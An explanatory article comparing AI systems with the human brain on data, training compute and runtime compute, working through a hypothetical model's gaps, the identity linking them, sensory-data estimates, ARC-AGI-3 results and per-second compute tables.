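# Sample efficiency, training compute efficiency and runtime efficiency: three ways of comparing AI with the human brain

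## The three comparisons and how they are related

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with the human brain, a working example of general intelligence. A brain learns from limited experience, in a limited number of years, with limited computation, which shows that this level of efficiency is possible. A large gap in efficiency between AI and the brain suggests that AI could improve a great deal without more or better computers.

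*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, poses the question in its usual form. It estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 1e24 computer operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and that training GPT-6, then a hypothetical successor to OpenAI's language model GPT-4, would take 1e29. If each operation were equally useful in both, the AI would be about 100,000 times less efficient than a person.

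That answer is about total computation. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares data instead, and finds that the leading models are trained on close to a million times as many words as a person takes in while growing up. For a second of thought, however, AI can need less computation than the brain. All three comparisons are fair, but they measure different things, and a forecaster who uses a number from one for another can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

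### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. The ratios in this subject are so large that people count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. For example, 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000.

A language model is a large set of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. People often compare a parameter to a synapse, the junction through which one brain cell influences another. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word.

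In these debates, "software" means everything that improves AI other than more computing hardware: algorithms, data, training methods and ways of using a trained model. Better software lets a developer reach the same ability with less computation. Researchers express this as effective compute, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, defines as the actual training computation multiplied by the efficiency gain from software. If this year's software is ten times as efficient as last year's, a training run of 1e26 FLOP has an effective compute of 1e27 FLOP relative to last year.

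A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very rapid progress in which AI does the research that improves AI software, while the hardware stays fixed. Better software makes the AI systems smarter or more numerous, so they do more research and improve the software again. These two effects involve different kinds of efficiency. Epoch AI points out that the number of AIs grows when each one takes less compute to run, and that this runtime efficiency is separate from the training efficiency that its estimates of software progress measure.

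### Three kinds of efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. Patel offers it as one definition of intelligence, describing it as how much of a field someone has to see before they can work in it fluently. It does not depend on how much computation the learner uses, so a learner that spent a year thinking about each page would still be sample-efficient if it needed only a few pages.

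Training compute efficiency is how little total computation a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. The amount of data matters only through the computation needed to process it. When Epoch AI reports that AI software improves several-fold each year, it means that the training computation needed for a fixed capability falls by that factor.

Runtime efficiency is how little computation a trained system needs for each second of thought, or each piece of work, at a given quality. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses it for its simplest measure of software, which doubles when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of the AI. The paper also converts gains in ability and speed into an equivalent number of copies. So a "doubling of software" can mean half the training computation in one text and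 twice as many running copies in another.

Each kind of efficiency has a matching gap, which is the amount the AI uses divided by the amount the brain uses. The data gap compares data, the training gap compares total computation for learning, and the runtime gap compares computation per second of thought. A gap above 1 means the AI uses more. Because a gap compares only inputs, it measures relative efficiency only if the brain and the AI end up equally able. This is why Davidson and colleagues attach an "if" to their factor of 100,000. Current models are better than almost anyone at some tasks and worse than a competent adult at others, so none of these gaps is exact.

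### What the brain uses

The usual figure for the brain's rate of computation comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer running at 1e15 FLOP/s could perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and finds estimates from 1e13 to 1e17 plausible. The figure does not assume that neurons do anything like floating-point arithmetic.

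Forethought assumes 30 years of learning, or about 1e9 seconds, including nights. Multiplying this time by the brain's computation rate gives 1e24 FLOP, the lifetime learning compute that most of these comparisons use.

The brain has about 1e14 synapses, though Carlsmith cites counts up to ten times higher. To estimate how much data the brain learns from, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years, that comes to about 2e8 words by adulthood, not counting what the person sees and touches.

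All of these figures are rough. The word count also stops at adulthood, while the count of seconds runs to age thirty. Counting words to age thirty would give 3.5e8, but this correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the brain's FLOP/s, whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

### What a language model uses

For a language model the arithmetic is much firmer. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out two approximations that the field still uses. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

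- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- running compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition, because for each token the computer multiplies every parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. Training needs this forward pass too, followed by a backward pass that traces the model's error back through the network. At each layer, the computer calculates how to change the parameters and what error to pass to the layer before. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counts each of these two calculations as taking about as much computation as the forward pass. That adds 4 FLOP to the original 2, for a total of 6.

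N here is the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. For these models, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training AI, counts the parameters that all tokens share plus those in the blocks that a token passes through. The total number of parameters in a mixture of experts can therefore be several times N, while the compute needed to run the model depends on N.

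Both formulas are approximate. *Hugging Carbon* lets the factor of 6 vary between 5 and 8 with the model's design. The formulas also leave out most of the computation used to compare each token with earlier ones in the text, which is part of the attention mechanism. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* ignores attention because it usually took less than 10 percent of the computation in models of that time, but the share grows with the length of the text. In the plain design that Kaplan and colleagues analysed, these comparisons take as much computation as everything else combined once the number of tokens is twelve times the number of entries in the model's internal vectors. For vectors of 10,000 entries, that happens at 120,000 tokens, and running the model then takes twice the computation the formula gives. Finally, 6ND covers one training run and none of the experiments that led up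 to it. All these errors are much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates for the brain.

### One model, three gaps

Our example is a hypothetical model with 1e12 active parameters, trained on 4e13 tokens, and we count 10 output tokens as one second of thought. The sizes are realistic. Patel estimates that frontier models have roughly 5e12 parameters and are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the example could be a model of that size with a fifth of its parameters active.

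Training this model takes 6 × 1e12 × 4e13 = 2.4e26 FLOP. Generating each token takes 2 × 1e12 = 2e12 FLOP, so a second of thought, or 10 tokens, takes 2e13 FLOP.

| | Brain | Hypothetical model | Model ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for learning | 2e8 words | 4e13 tokens | 200,000 |
| Computation for learning | 1e24 FLOP | 2.4e26 FLOP | 240 |
| Computation per second of thought | 1e15 FLOP/s | 2e13 FLOP/s | 1/50 |

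The same system is far behind the brain on data, moderately behind on training computation, and ahead on running computation. A reader might conclude from the data comparison alone that AI software could improve by a factor of 200,000 before it matched the brain, or from the running computation comparison alone that it had already overtaken the brain.

The table counts each word as one token, which slightly overstates the brain's advantage in sample efficiency. In the text collection that Kaplan and colleagues used, 1.62e10 words became 2.29e10 tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. At that rate, the data gap is a factor of about 140,000.

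The choice of 10 tokens per second matters more. It is a convention for how much text corresponds to a second of human thinking, and nobody has measured the right value. The model would have to produce 500 tokens per second to use as much computation as the brain, so it would still use less if the right value were ten times higher.

An error in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is more serious. It changes the training and runtime gaps by the same factor and doesn't affect the data gap. At 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of the range Carlsmith finds plausible, the training gap rises from 240 to 24,000, and the model uses twice as much computation per second as the brain. At 1e17, the top of the range, the training gap falls to 2.4, and the model uses a five-thousandth as much computation per second as the brain. The model is therefore probably more efficient than the brain at runtime, but it is less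 efficient in training at every value in the range.

### The identity that links the gaps

The three results look inconsistent until one asks how much computation goes into each piece of data. For any learner, the total computation for learning equals the number of pieces of data multiplied by the average computation per piece. Writing this down for the AI and for the brain, and dividing one by the other, gives an identity:

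training gap = data gap × (AI compute per datum ÷ brain compute per datum)

The hypothetical model uses 6e12 FLOP per training token. The brain uses 1e24 FLOP over 2e8 words, or 5e15 FLOP per word, which is about 833 times as much. Because the model reads 200,000 times as much text, its total training compute is about 200,000 / 833 = 240 times the brain's.

The brain does so much computation per word partly because it has a hundred times as many synapses as the model has active parameters, and partly because it runs for longer per word. The 2e8 words arrive over 1e9 seconds, an average of one every five seconds, and the brain works throughout, including while nobody is speaking. Some of that work goes into making sense of what the person has heard, and a lot of it goes into seeing, moving and sleeping. The identity divides all of the computation by the number of words, whatever it was used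 for, so 5e15 FLOP is an average per word and does not show how much computation the brain needs to learn one.

The runtime gap fits into the same arithmetic. A training token costs three times as much as a token of output (6N against 2N), which gives a second version of the identity:

training gap = 3 × runtime gap × (AI reading time ÷ brain learning time)

Here "reading time" is how long one copy of the model would take to read its training data at its thinking speed. At 10 tokens a second, 4e13 tokens take 4e12 seconds, or about 127,000 years, which is 4,000 times the brain's 1e9 seconds. Three times 4,000, divided by 50, is again 240. A model can therefore use less compute per second than a brain and still use more compute in training, because its training contains so many more seconds of reading.

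In the first version of the identity, the choice of what to count as a datum changes the data gap but not the training gap. In one calculation, Forethought credits the brain with one data point per second, or 1e9 over thirty years. On that count, the data gap for the hypothetical model is 40,000 rather than 200,000. The brain's computation per datum also falls by a factor of five, to 1e15 FLOP, so the training gap is still 240.

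A change in the AI can likewise alter one gap without affecting another. Suppose a new training method let the model reach the same ability with a tenth of the data, by doing ten times as much computation on each token. The data gap would fall to 20,000, but the training gap would stay at 240 because the total computation would be the same.

Forecasters sometimes set the gaps separately. Forethought considers an AI that can replace all the human researchers at an AI company, which it calls ASARA, and assumes that training it takes 1e28 FLOP, a training gap of 10,000. The same calculation assumes that ASARA matches a human expert when using the same amount of compute at runtime, a runtime gap of 1. Both assumptions can hold at once, because an AI that needs no more compute than a brain to run may still have been trained on far more data.

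### One bill or two

In the brain, learning and thinking are the same activity, because the cells that process a sentence also change as a result. There is no separate training period, so the brain's lifetime computation is its rate of computation multiplied by its learning time.

AI developers use compute separately for training a model and for running it. In Carlsmith's example from image recognition, the network ResNet-152 uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. For a language model, the two formulas imply that training takes as much compute as writing three tokens for every token of training data, or 1.2e14 tokens for the hypothetical model.

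A developer trains a model once and can then copy its parameters with very little further compute, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. Patel notes that because developers can spread training over billions of sessions, it can be very inefficient and still be worthwhile. If a million copies of the hypothetical model ran continuously at 10 tokens a second, the compute used to run them would exceed the training compute after about 140 days. Each copy's share of the training compute would be 2.4e20 FLOP, about 4,000 times less than the 1e24 FLOP that goes into one person's learning.

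An employer choosing between people and AI systems would care about that share. For the forecaster's question, the relevant figure is the full 2.4e26 FLOP, because the developer has to use all of it before the first copy exists, and a similar amount again to train any successor from scratch.

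## Comparing the data needed to learn

The hypothetical model's 200,000-fold data gap came from counting words. Other ways of counting can put the ratio in the millions, or below 1, meaning the model needed less data than the person. The result depends mostly on what counts as data, when the count begins, and whether it covers a whole education or only the next skill.

### What counts as data

Words are the easiest data to count. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child meets, estimates that a child is exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year. That makes 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve, which the organisers round up to 100 million. Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour comes to nearly 12 million a year, well above this range, although children read more as they grow up. The hypothetical model's 4e13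 tokens are 400,000 times as many as 100 million words, and about 1.7 million times as many as 24 million. The word count is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or so, which is small by the standards of this subject.

Some of that gap is due to breadth, since a frontier model learns dozens of languages and gains a working knowledge of most professions. Comparing word counts works best for abilities that people and models share, such as holding a conversation or writing a short program.

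A child also sees, hears and touches things, and measured in bits, words are a tiny part of what comes in. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, estimated the visual part for a four-year-old. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres. LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second and that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours:

2e6 fibres × 10 bytes/s × 16,000 hours × 3,600 s ≈ 1.15e15 bytes

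A training set of 1e13 tokens, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2e13 bytes. By this count, the four-year-old has received 57 times as much data as the language model.

Several of the inputs need correcting. Ten bytes a second is 80 bits a second, much more than a nerve fibre carries. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, a review, cites measurements of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of cells in the guinea pig's retina, and of only 2 to 3 in rabbits shown flashing spots. About 10 bits a second is a reasonable average. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps 20 percent. The total is then 1.2e7 bits a second, or 2.4e15 bits over the 2e8 seconds a child is awake before turning twelve.

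The estimate for text also needs correcting. Training sets have grown to about 4e13 tokens. A token is about four characters long, and each character of English carries about 1 bit of information after removing what is predictable, so a token holds about 4 bits rather than the 16 used to store it. The training set then contains 1.6e14 bits, which still leaves the child ahead by a factor of 15.

Even the corrected figure depends on where along the visual pathway it is measured. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, gives rates for three points, and its rate for the optic nerve is a twelfth of the figure above. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* adds an estimate by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister of the rate at which human behaviour expresses information, averaged over activities such as typing, reading and solving a Rubik's cube. The table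 shows the total for each rate over 2e8 seconds, compared with 1.6e14 bits of text.

| Where the bits are counted | Bits per second | Bits by age 12 | Model ÷ child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 1e10 | 2e18 | 1/12,500 |
| Optic nerve, corrected estimate | 1.2e7 | 2.4e15 | 1/15 |
| Optic nerve, *The restless brain* | 1e6 | 2e14 | 0.8 |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 1e4 | 2e12 | 80 |
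| Human behaviour | 10 | 2e9 | 80,000 |

The last row is within a factor of about five of the answer from counting words.

Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* counts sensory input in tokens and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. With 1e11 as a middle value, the gap between AI and humans is a factor of 400. A total of 1e11 tokens is about 260 per waking second, so each token has to represent about 45,000 bits in the optic nerve.

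Raw bits are a poor measure of what there is to learn. At the corrected rate, a child who looks around a room for one minute receives about 7e8 bits, more than in all the words they will hear by the age of twelve. But the child plainly learns less from that minute than from those words. Most of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment before, while people write text to tell each other things. Anyone who counts a child's sensory input should also count the images, sound and video that developers now use in training, which would increase the model's side of the ratio.

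People who lack a sense provide a more direct test of whether sensory data produces general intelligence. Patel notes that blind people and deaf people may lack abilities tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. The same is true of many people who are both deaf and blind. Estimates of vision's share of all sensory input range from about half to more than 99 percent. At 99 percent, a blind twelve-year-old has received about 2.4e13 bits, and the ratio of AI training data to human sensory data rises from 1/15 to about 7. If losing 99 percent of the data makes no difference to general intelligence, that data cannot have produced it.

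A good reply is that the senses overlap. A blind child learns by touch and hearing that objects persist, fall when dropped and fit inside one another, and a deafblind child learns much of this by touch alone. So the argument shows that most sensory bits are redundant, but not that a person could do without non-verbal experience altogether. Nobody has ever learned from words alone, as a text-only model does. Deafblind children also tend to get intensive individual teaching, so their data may be better chosen as well as scarcer.

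Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This argument is less convincing, because sign languages are full languages and a child in a signing household may take in about as much language as a hearing child. The case of blind people is strong evidence against treating optic-nerve bits as the relevant data, but weak evidence about how much a smaller stream of experience contributes.

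### Where learning starts

A teenager can learn to drive with 20 to 30 hours of practice. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with the company's supervised self-driving system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 17 million times Patel's figure of 20 hours for a teenager.

But the teenager has spent sixteen years watching things move before the first driving lesson. At sixteen waking hours a day, that is about 93,000 hours of experience, and including it reduces the gap to a factor of about 3,600. This fits Patel's estimate of at least three to four orders of magnitude. Waymo's driverless cars have covered only about 200 million miles, which gives a factor of about 70, although the company also trains on billions of miles of simulated driving. Fleet mileage is a rough measure of training data, since companies select which recordings to use.

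It is unclear whether the gap would remain if AI started with as much earlier experience as a human learner. Nobody has produced a competent driver by giving a general learning method sixteen years' worth of video, games and books, followed by thirty hours of driving. If this were possible, a car company would probably have done it, because it would be far easier than what they do now. One counterargument is that such a model might be too large for the computer in a car, and that nobody has tried the approach at the necessary scale. The driving example shows that earlier experience accounts for a factor of several thousand, but what explains the rest of the gap will remain uncertain until someone does.

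Video games allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can change how a game looks without changing its rules. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then made versions that hid or altered one kind of cue at a time but kept the layout, the reward and the shortest route the same. For each version they recruited 120 new players online and told them the controls but nothing about the goal.

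| What the version changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders worked in an unusual way | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks replaced recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background textures hid what one can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects had misleading looks, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
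| As with the textures, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Knowing what a key is for helped players, but it mattered less than two more general assumptions, that things which stand out are worth a visit and that things which look alike behave alike. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 players went to the key first. With every visual cue removed, players moved about almost at random, and many said that they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average time of 20 minutes probably understates how long players needed, since those who quit were presumably doing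 worse.

We can see from probability theory why assumptions save so much data. A learner needs about log₂(1/p) bits of relevant evidence to settle on a hypothesis that it initially gives probability p. A video game player who gives "fetch the key, then open the door" a one-in-four chance needs 2 bits. A learner that considers a billion possible rules equally likely needs about 30 bits, and most of what happens on the screen provides no relevant evidence.

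The study also compared people with AI on a smaller game. People finished it with about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 after the experimenters changed the textures. A learning program of that time, which started with no knowledge of the world, needed about 4 million for either version. That is about 1,300 times as many as people needed in the original game, and about 600 times as many with the changed textures. The program could not solve the main game, so nobody measured the gap with every cue hidden. If hiding them all slowed people elevenfold on the smaller game as well, the program would still need about 120 times as many key presses, and those players would still know about gravity and how to steer with arrow keys. Prior knowledge explains a lot of the human advantage over the programs of 2018, but probably not all of it. Later game-playing programs need far less play, largely because they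 do more computation on each piece of experience.

One can also count evolution as the brain's pretraining, carried out over hundreds of millions of years, so that a newborn resembles a trained model more than an untrained one. The size of the genome limits how far this can be true. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values (2 bits), for a total of 6e9 bits, or 750 megabytes. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives an upper bound for the brain's storage of about 5 bits for each of 1e14 synapses, or 5e14 bits. The genome is about 80,000 times too small to set every synapse individually, and it also has to encode the rest of the body. It is also about 13,000 times smaller than a model with 5e12 parameters stored at 2 bytes each.

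So evolution cannot have passed down anything like a trained network's parameters. It could still have passed down a lot that helps with learning, because useful assumptions, such as "things that look alike behave alike", can be short. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions (the measures of error or reward that learning tries to improve), while the equivalent of training the parameters happens within each lifetime.

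On that reading, evolution did for the brain what researchers do for AI when they design a training method, and a fair comparison leaves out both. Anyone who counts evolution's many generations as part of a person's training should also count every failed experiment that led to the model's design, and arguably the centuries of human effort behind the text it learns from. Forecasters can use the genome argument to set an upper limit on the size of the inherited part, but not to estimate how hard that part would be to find.

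### A whole education or one more skill

An adult learning a new programming language builds on evolution and childhood, much as a model builds on pretraining. The marginal data gap is the difference in how much more data each needs to learn the next skill. Measuring this gap avoids most of the arguments about starting points.

Patel thinks the models do badly here too. AI companies pay specialists to produce examples for each skill, even converting old documents into well-formatted Word files. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. The firms that supply this work earn billions of dollars a year. An educated person can learn a programming language with help from far fewer experts.

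The models also practise more on each task than people do. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may try the same problem hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Whether those attempts count as data also depends on the definition. The model generates them itself, which takes computation, but the only outside information it needs is the task and a way to check the answer.

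A model can also learn without training, from material in its prompt. Current models can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or a new programming interface after reading its documentation once. A person would hardly need less. This kind of learning leaves the model's parameters unchanged and lasts only as long as the session, unless notes from it are saved. So the marginal gap may be about 1 for skills a model can pick up within a session, and in the hundreds or more for skills developers have to train into its parameters.

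The best measurements of learning within a session come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has, at most, five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, simple geometry and gravity.

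The score depends on how many actions a player needs to complete each level of a new game. The foundation chose actions because they can be counted for both people and machines, and because a player who tries everything blindly scores badly. Reasoning steps and other internal operations don't count, so a model can use any amount of computation before each move without penalty. The test therefore measures sample efficiency rather than computation.

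ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a human baseline from 458 members of the public who played in a San Francisco test centre, with one attempt at each game. About ten people typically tried each game, and at least two solved it. A score of 100 percent means completing every level at least as efficiently as the median player.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent. By July, the best verified score was 7.78 percent, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Astra needed fewer actions than the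 median person on 96 percent of levels. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it used an average of 51.7 percent fewer actions per level. By December, the updated GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with the same kind of adapter, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

The difference between 62.7 and 99.9 percent came from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, which tripled its score once it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long sessions. Zeng and colleagues got about 99 percent on the public games from models released before Astra, using software that had them write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. They reran low-scoring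 games with another model and kept the better score, which is more generous than scoring a single first attempt. Still, the models' parameters hadn't changed, so some of their apparent slowness to learn had come from the way people tested them. Human players remember the reasons for their last move, so the set-up that preserves reasoning seems fairer for comparing models with people.

The gap of one half is hard to interpret. The foundation paid its human players $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer moves, so they had little reason to think hard before pressing a key. They might have used far fewer moves if they had been rewarded for it. The games are also small and predictable, and according to Buntz, ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

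Training on similar puzzles may also have helped. The foundation believes it did on the two earlier versions of the test. While solving one of the older puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's standard colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned. Even allowing for all this, people no longer have a clear advantage in learning a small unfamiliar game from few actions, whereas in March their advantage was overwhelming.

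### Whether sample efficiency has improved

Patel, writing in June 2026, doubted that training had become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and attributed most of the progress to more and better data. One piece of evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Patel's argument is that rivals can extract data from a closed model by asking it questions, but can't extract its training methods that way, so data must be what matters. This is plausible but not conclusive, because methods also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs, and a rival may invent its own.

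The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is real progress in learning from few actions, but it doesn't contradict Patel. If developers achieved it by training on large numbers of games and reasoning problems, they would have narrowed the marginal gap, because the models need less data to learn the next game, but widened the total gap, because the models used more data beforehand.

Isolating the effect of the learning method requires holding the data fixed. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles from the first version of the test, with no other text or images. After an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card, it solved 44 percent of the public evaluation puzzles. The winner of a 2020 competition on the same kind of puzzle had solved about 20 percent of a private set by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The two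 sets differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Vakde's network also solved only 7 percent of the puzzles on the second version of the test. Still, the result shows that better methods can get much more out of a very small amount of data.

The BabyLM competition applies the same principle to language, limiting training data to 100 million words in one category and 10 million in another. Frontier developers publish nothing comparable for their own models. There is therefore strong evidence that learning within a session has improved, but little public evidence about whether pretraining, which produces the gap of 200,000, has improved too.

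### The gap under each choice

The total count in words is needed to estimate how much text a developer must collect for a new model, and a marginal count is needed to estimate how soon a finished model could take up an unfamiliar job. In the table, the first four rows use the hypothetical model's 4e13 tokens, the driving rows use Tesla's fleet, and the 2018 rows use the smaller of the two games.

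| What is counted | Person | AI | AI ÷ person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, to age 12 | 1e8 | 4e13 | 400,000 |
| Words, to adulthood | 2e8 | 4e13 | 200,000 |
| Sensory tokens, to adulthood | 1e11 | 4e13 | 400 |
| Optic-nerve bits, to age 12 | 2.4e15 | 1.6e14 | 1/15 |
| Driving, practice only | 20 hours | 3.3e8 hours | 17 million |
| Driving, with 16 years of life | 93,000 hours | 3.3e8 hours | 3,600 |
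| New video game, 2018 | 3,000 key presses | 4 million | 1,300 |
| The same game with changed textures | 6,500 key presses | 4 million | 600 |
| New ARC-AGI-3 level, 2026 | median player's actions | about half as many | 1/2 |

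## Comparing the compute used per second of thought

Once a person or a model has learned a skill, the amount of data it took to learn doesn't affect the compute needed to use it. Runtime efficiency depends instead on how much compute each second of thought uses. The hypothetical model's fiftyfold advantage over the brain assumes that the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s and that a second of thought is equivalent to 10 tokens, and both figures are uncertain.

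### Where the brain's figure comes from

Carlsmith relies mainly on counting signals. A neuron fires by sending an electrical spike down a branching fibre, and the spike reaches each receiving neuron through a synapse. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's own summary of the work, gives the numbers:

- 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 1e13 to 1e15 signals per second
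- 1e13 to 1e15 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

One FLOP is enough for the simplest model of a signal, in which the signal adds a number to the receiving neuron's running total. The upper figure of 100 allows for more complicated effects. A total of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons to compute when it fires. Carlsmith guesses that learning fits within the same range and that the brain's other forms of signalling add little, mostly because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

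Scaling up from the retina gives a much less certain answer. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work could be done with 1e9 calculations a second, which suggests 1e12 to 1e15 for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately need 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, which suggests 1e16 to 1e20. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight, partly because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

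All of these are estimates of how much computation would be enough. Carlsmith compares the task to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying an old one. The old bridge shows that a certain number is sufficient, but a better design might use fewer. So if a model matches a person on less than 1e15 FLOP/s, the estimate for the brain may have been too high, and the model may not be more efficient than the brain.

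Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that 1e14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound for an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, prefers the low end for synapses and firing rates, which gives 1e13 to 1e14 signals a second, and allows 1 FLOP for each. Byrnes would reduce this by perhaps another factor of 100, because imitating neurons takes more compute than doing what they do directly. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them.

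Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs about 8.3e13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that one PC with this card could run such an AI at human speed, once researchers knew how to build it and had spent a few years making it efficient.

The calculator example shows that imitation is wasteful, but not how wasteful imitating a brain would be, and Byrnes doesn't derive the factor of 100. The forecast also depends on software that nobody has written. The forecast is better read as an argument that runtime efficiency could improve a lot than as a measurement of the brain. If the brain's rate is 1e14, the hypothetical model uses a fifth as much compute per second.

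### What to hold equal

The simplest way to compare a model with a person is to assume that both produce output at the same speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts the speed of human thought at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, uses 10 words a second, or about 13 tokens. The hypothetical model's speed of 10 tokens a second falls between these two estimates.

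But a token of the model's reasoning may accomplish less than a token's worth of human thought. It is fairer to compare equal work, by dividing all the tokens a model uses on a job by the time a person needs for it. Epoch AI does this with software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On a task that takes a person an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, including its hidden reasoning. That is 28 to 280 tokens for each second of the person's time. If the hypothetical model needed as many, it would use 5.6e13 to 5.6e14 FLOP per human second, or 3 to 28 times the figure for equal speed.

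Even this leaves out failed attempts and the text the model reads. If half the attempts fail and the task is rerun until it works, the average compute per completed task doubles. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that a coding agent reads 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, and that it can reuse earlier calculations for 80 percent of the tokens it reads. Each of the remaining 5,000 takes about as much compute as a token it writes, so reading multiplies the total by six. Including failures raises the factor to twelve. The table applies each method to the hypothetical model across Carlsmith's range.

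| Brain's FLOP/s | Model ÷ brain, equal speed | Equal work, output only | Equal work, with reading and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 2 | 6 to 56 | 67 to 670 |
| 1e14 | 1/5 | 0.6 to 6 | 7 to 67 |
| 1e15 | 1/50 | 1/18 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 7 |
| 1e16 | 1/500 | 1/180 to 1/18 | 1/15 to 0.7 |
| 1e17 | 1/5,000 | 1/1,800 to 1/180 | 1/150 to 1/15 |

At the central estimate for the brain, the model's fiftyfold advantage disappears. Forethought's assumption that AI matches a human expert per unit of runtime compute is within the last column's range for 1e15. The factor of twelve is only an illustration, because agents differ widely in how much they read and how often they fail, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The more recent *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* proposes tracking whether future systems can stay within the low millions to low tens of millions of tokens per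 human workday. Ten million tokens over eight hours is about 350 a second, slightly above the top of the range for GPT-5.

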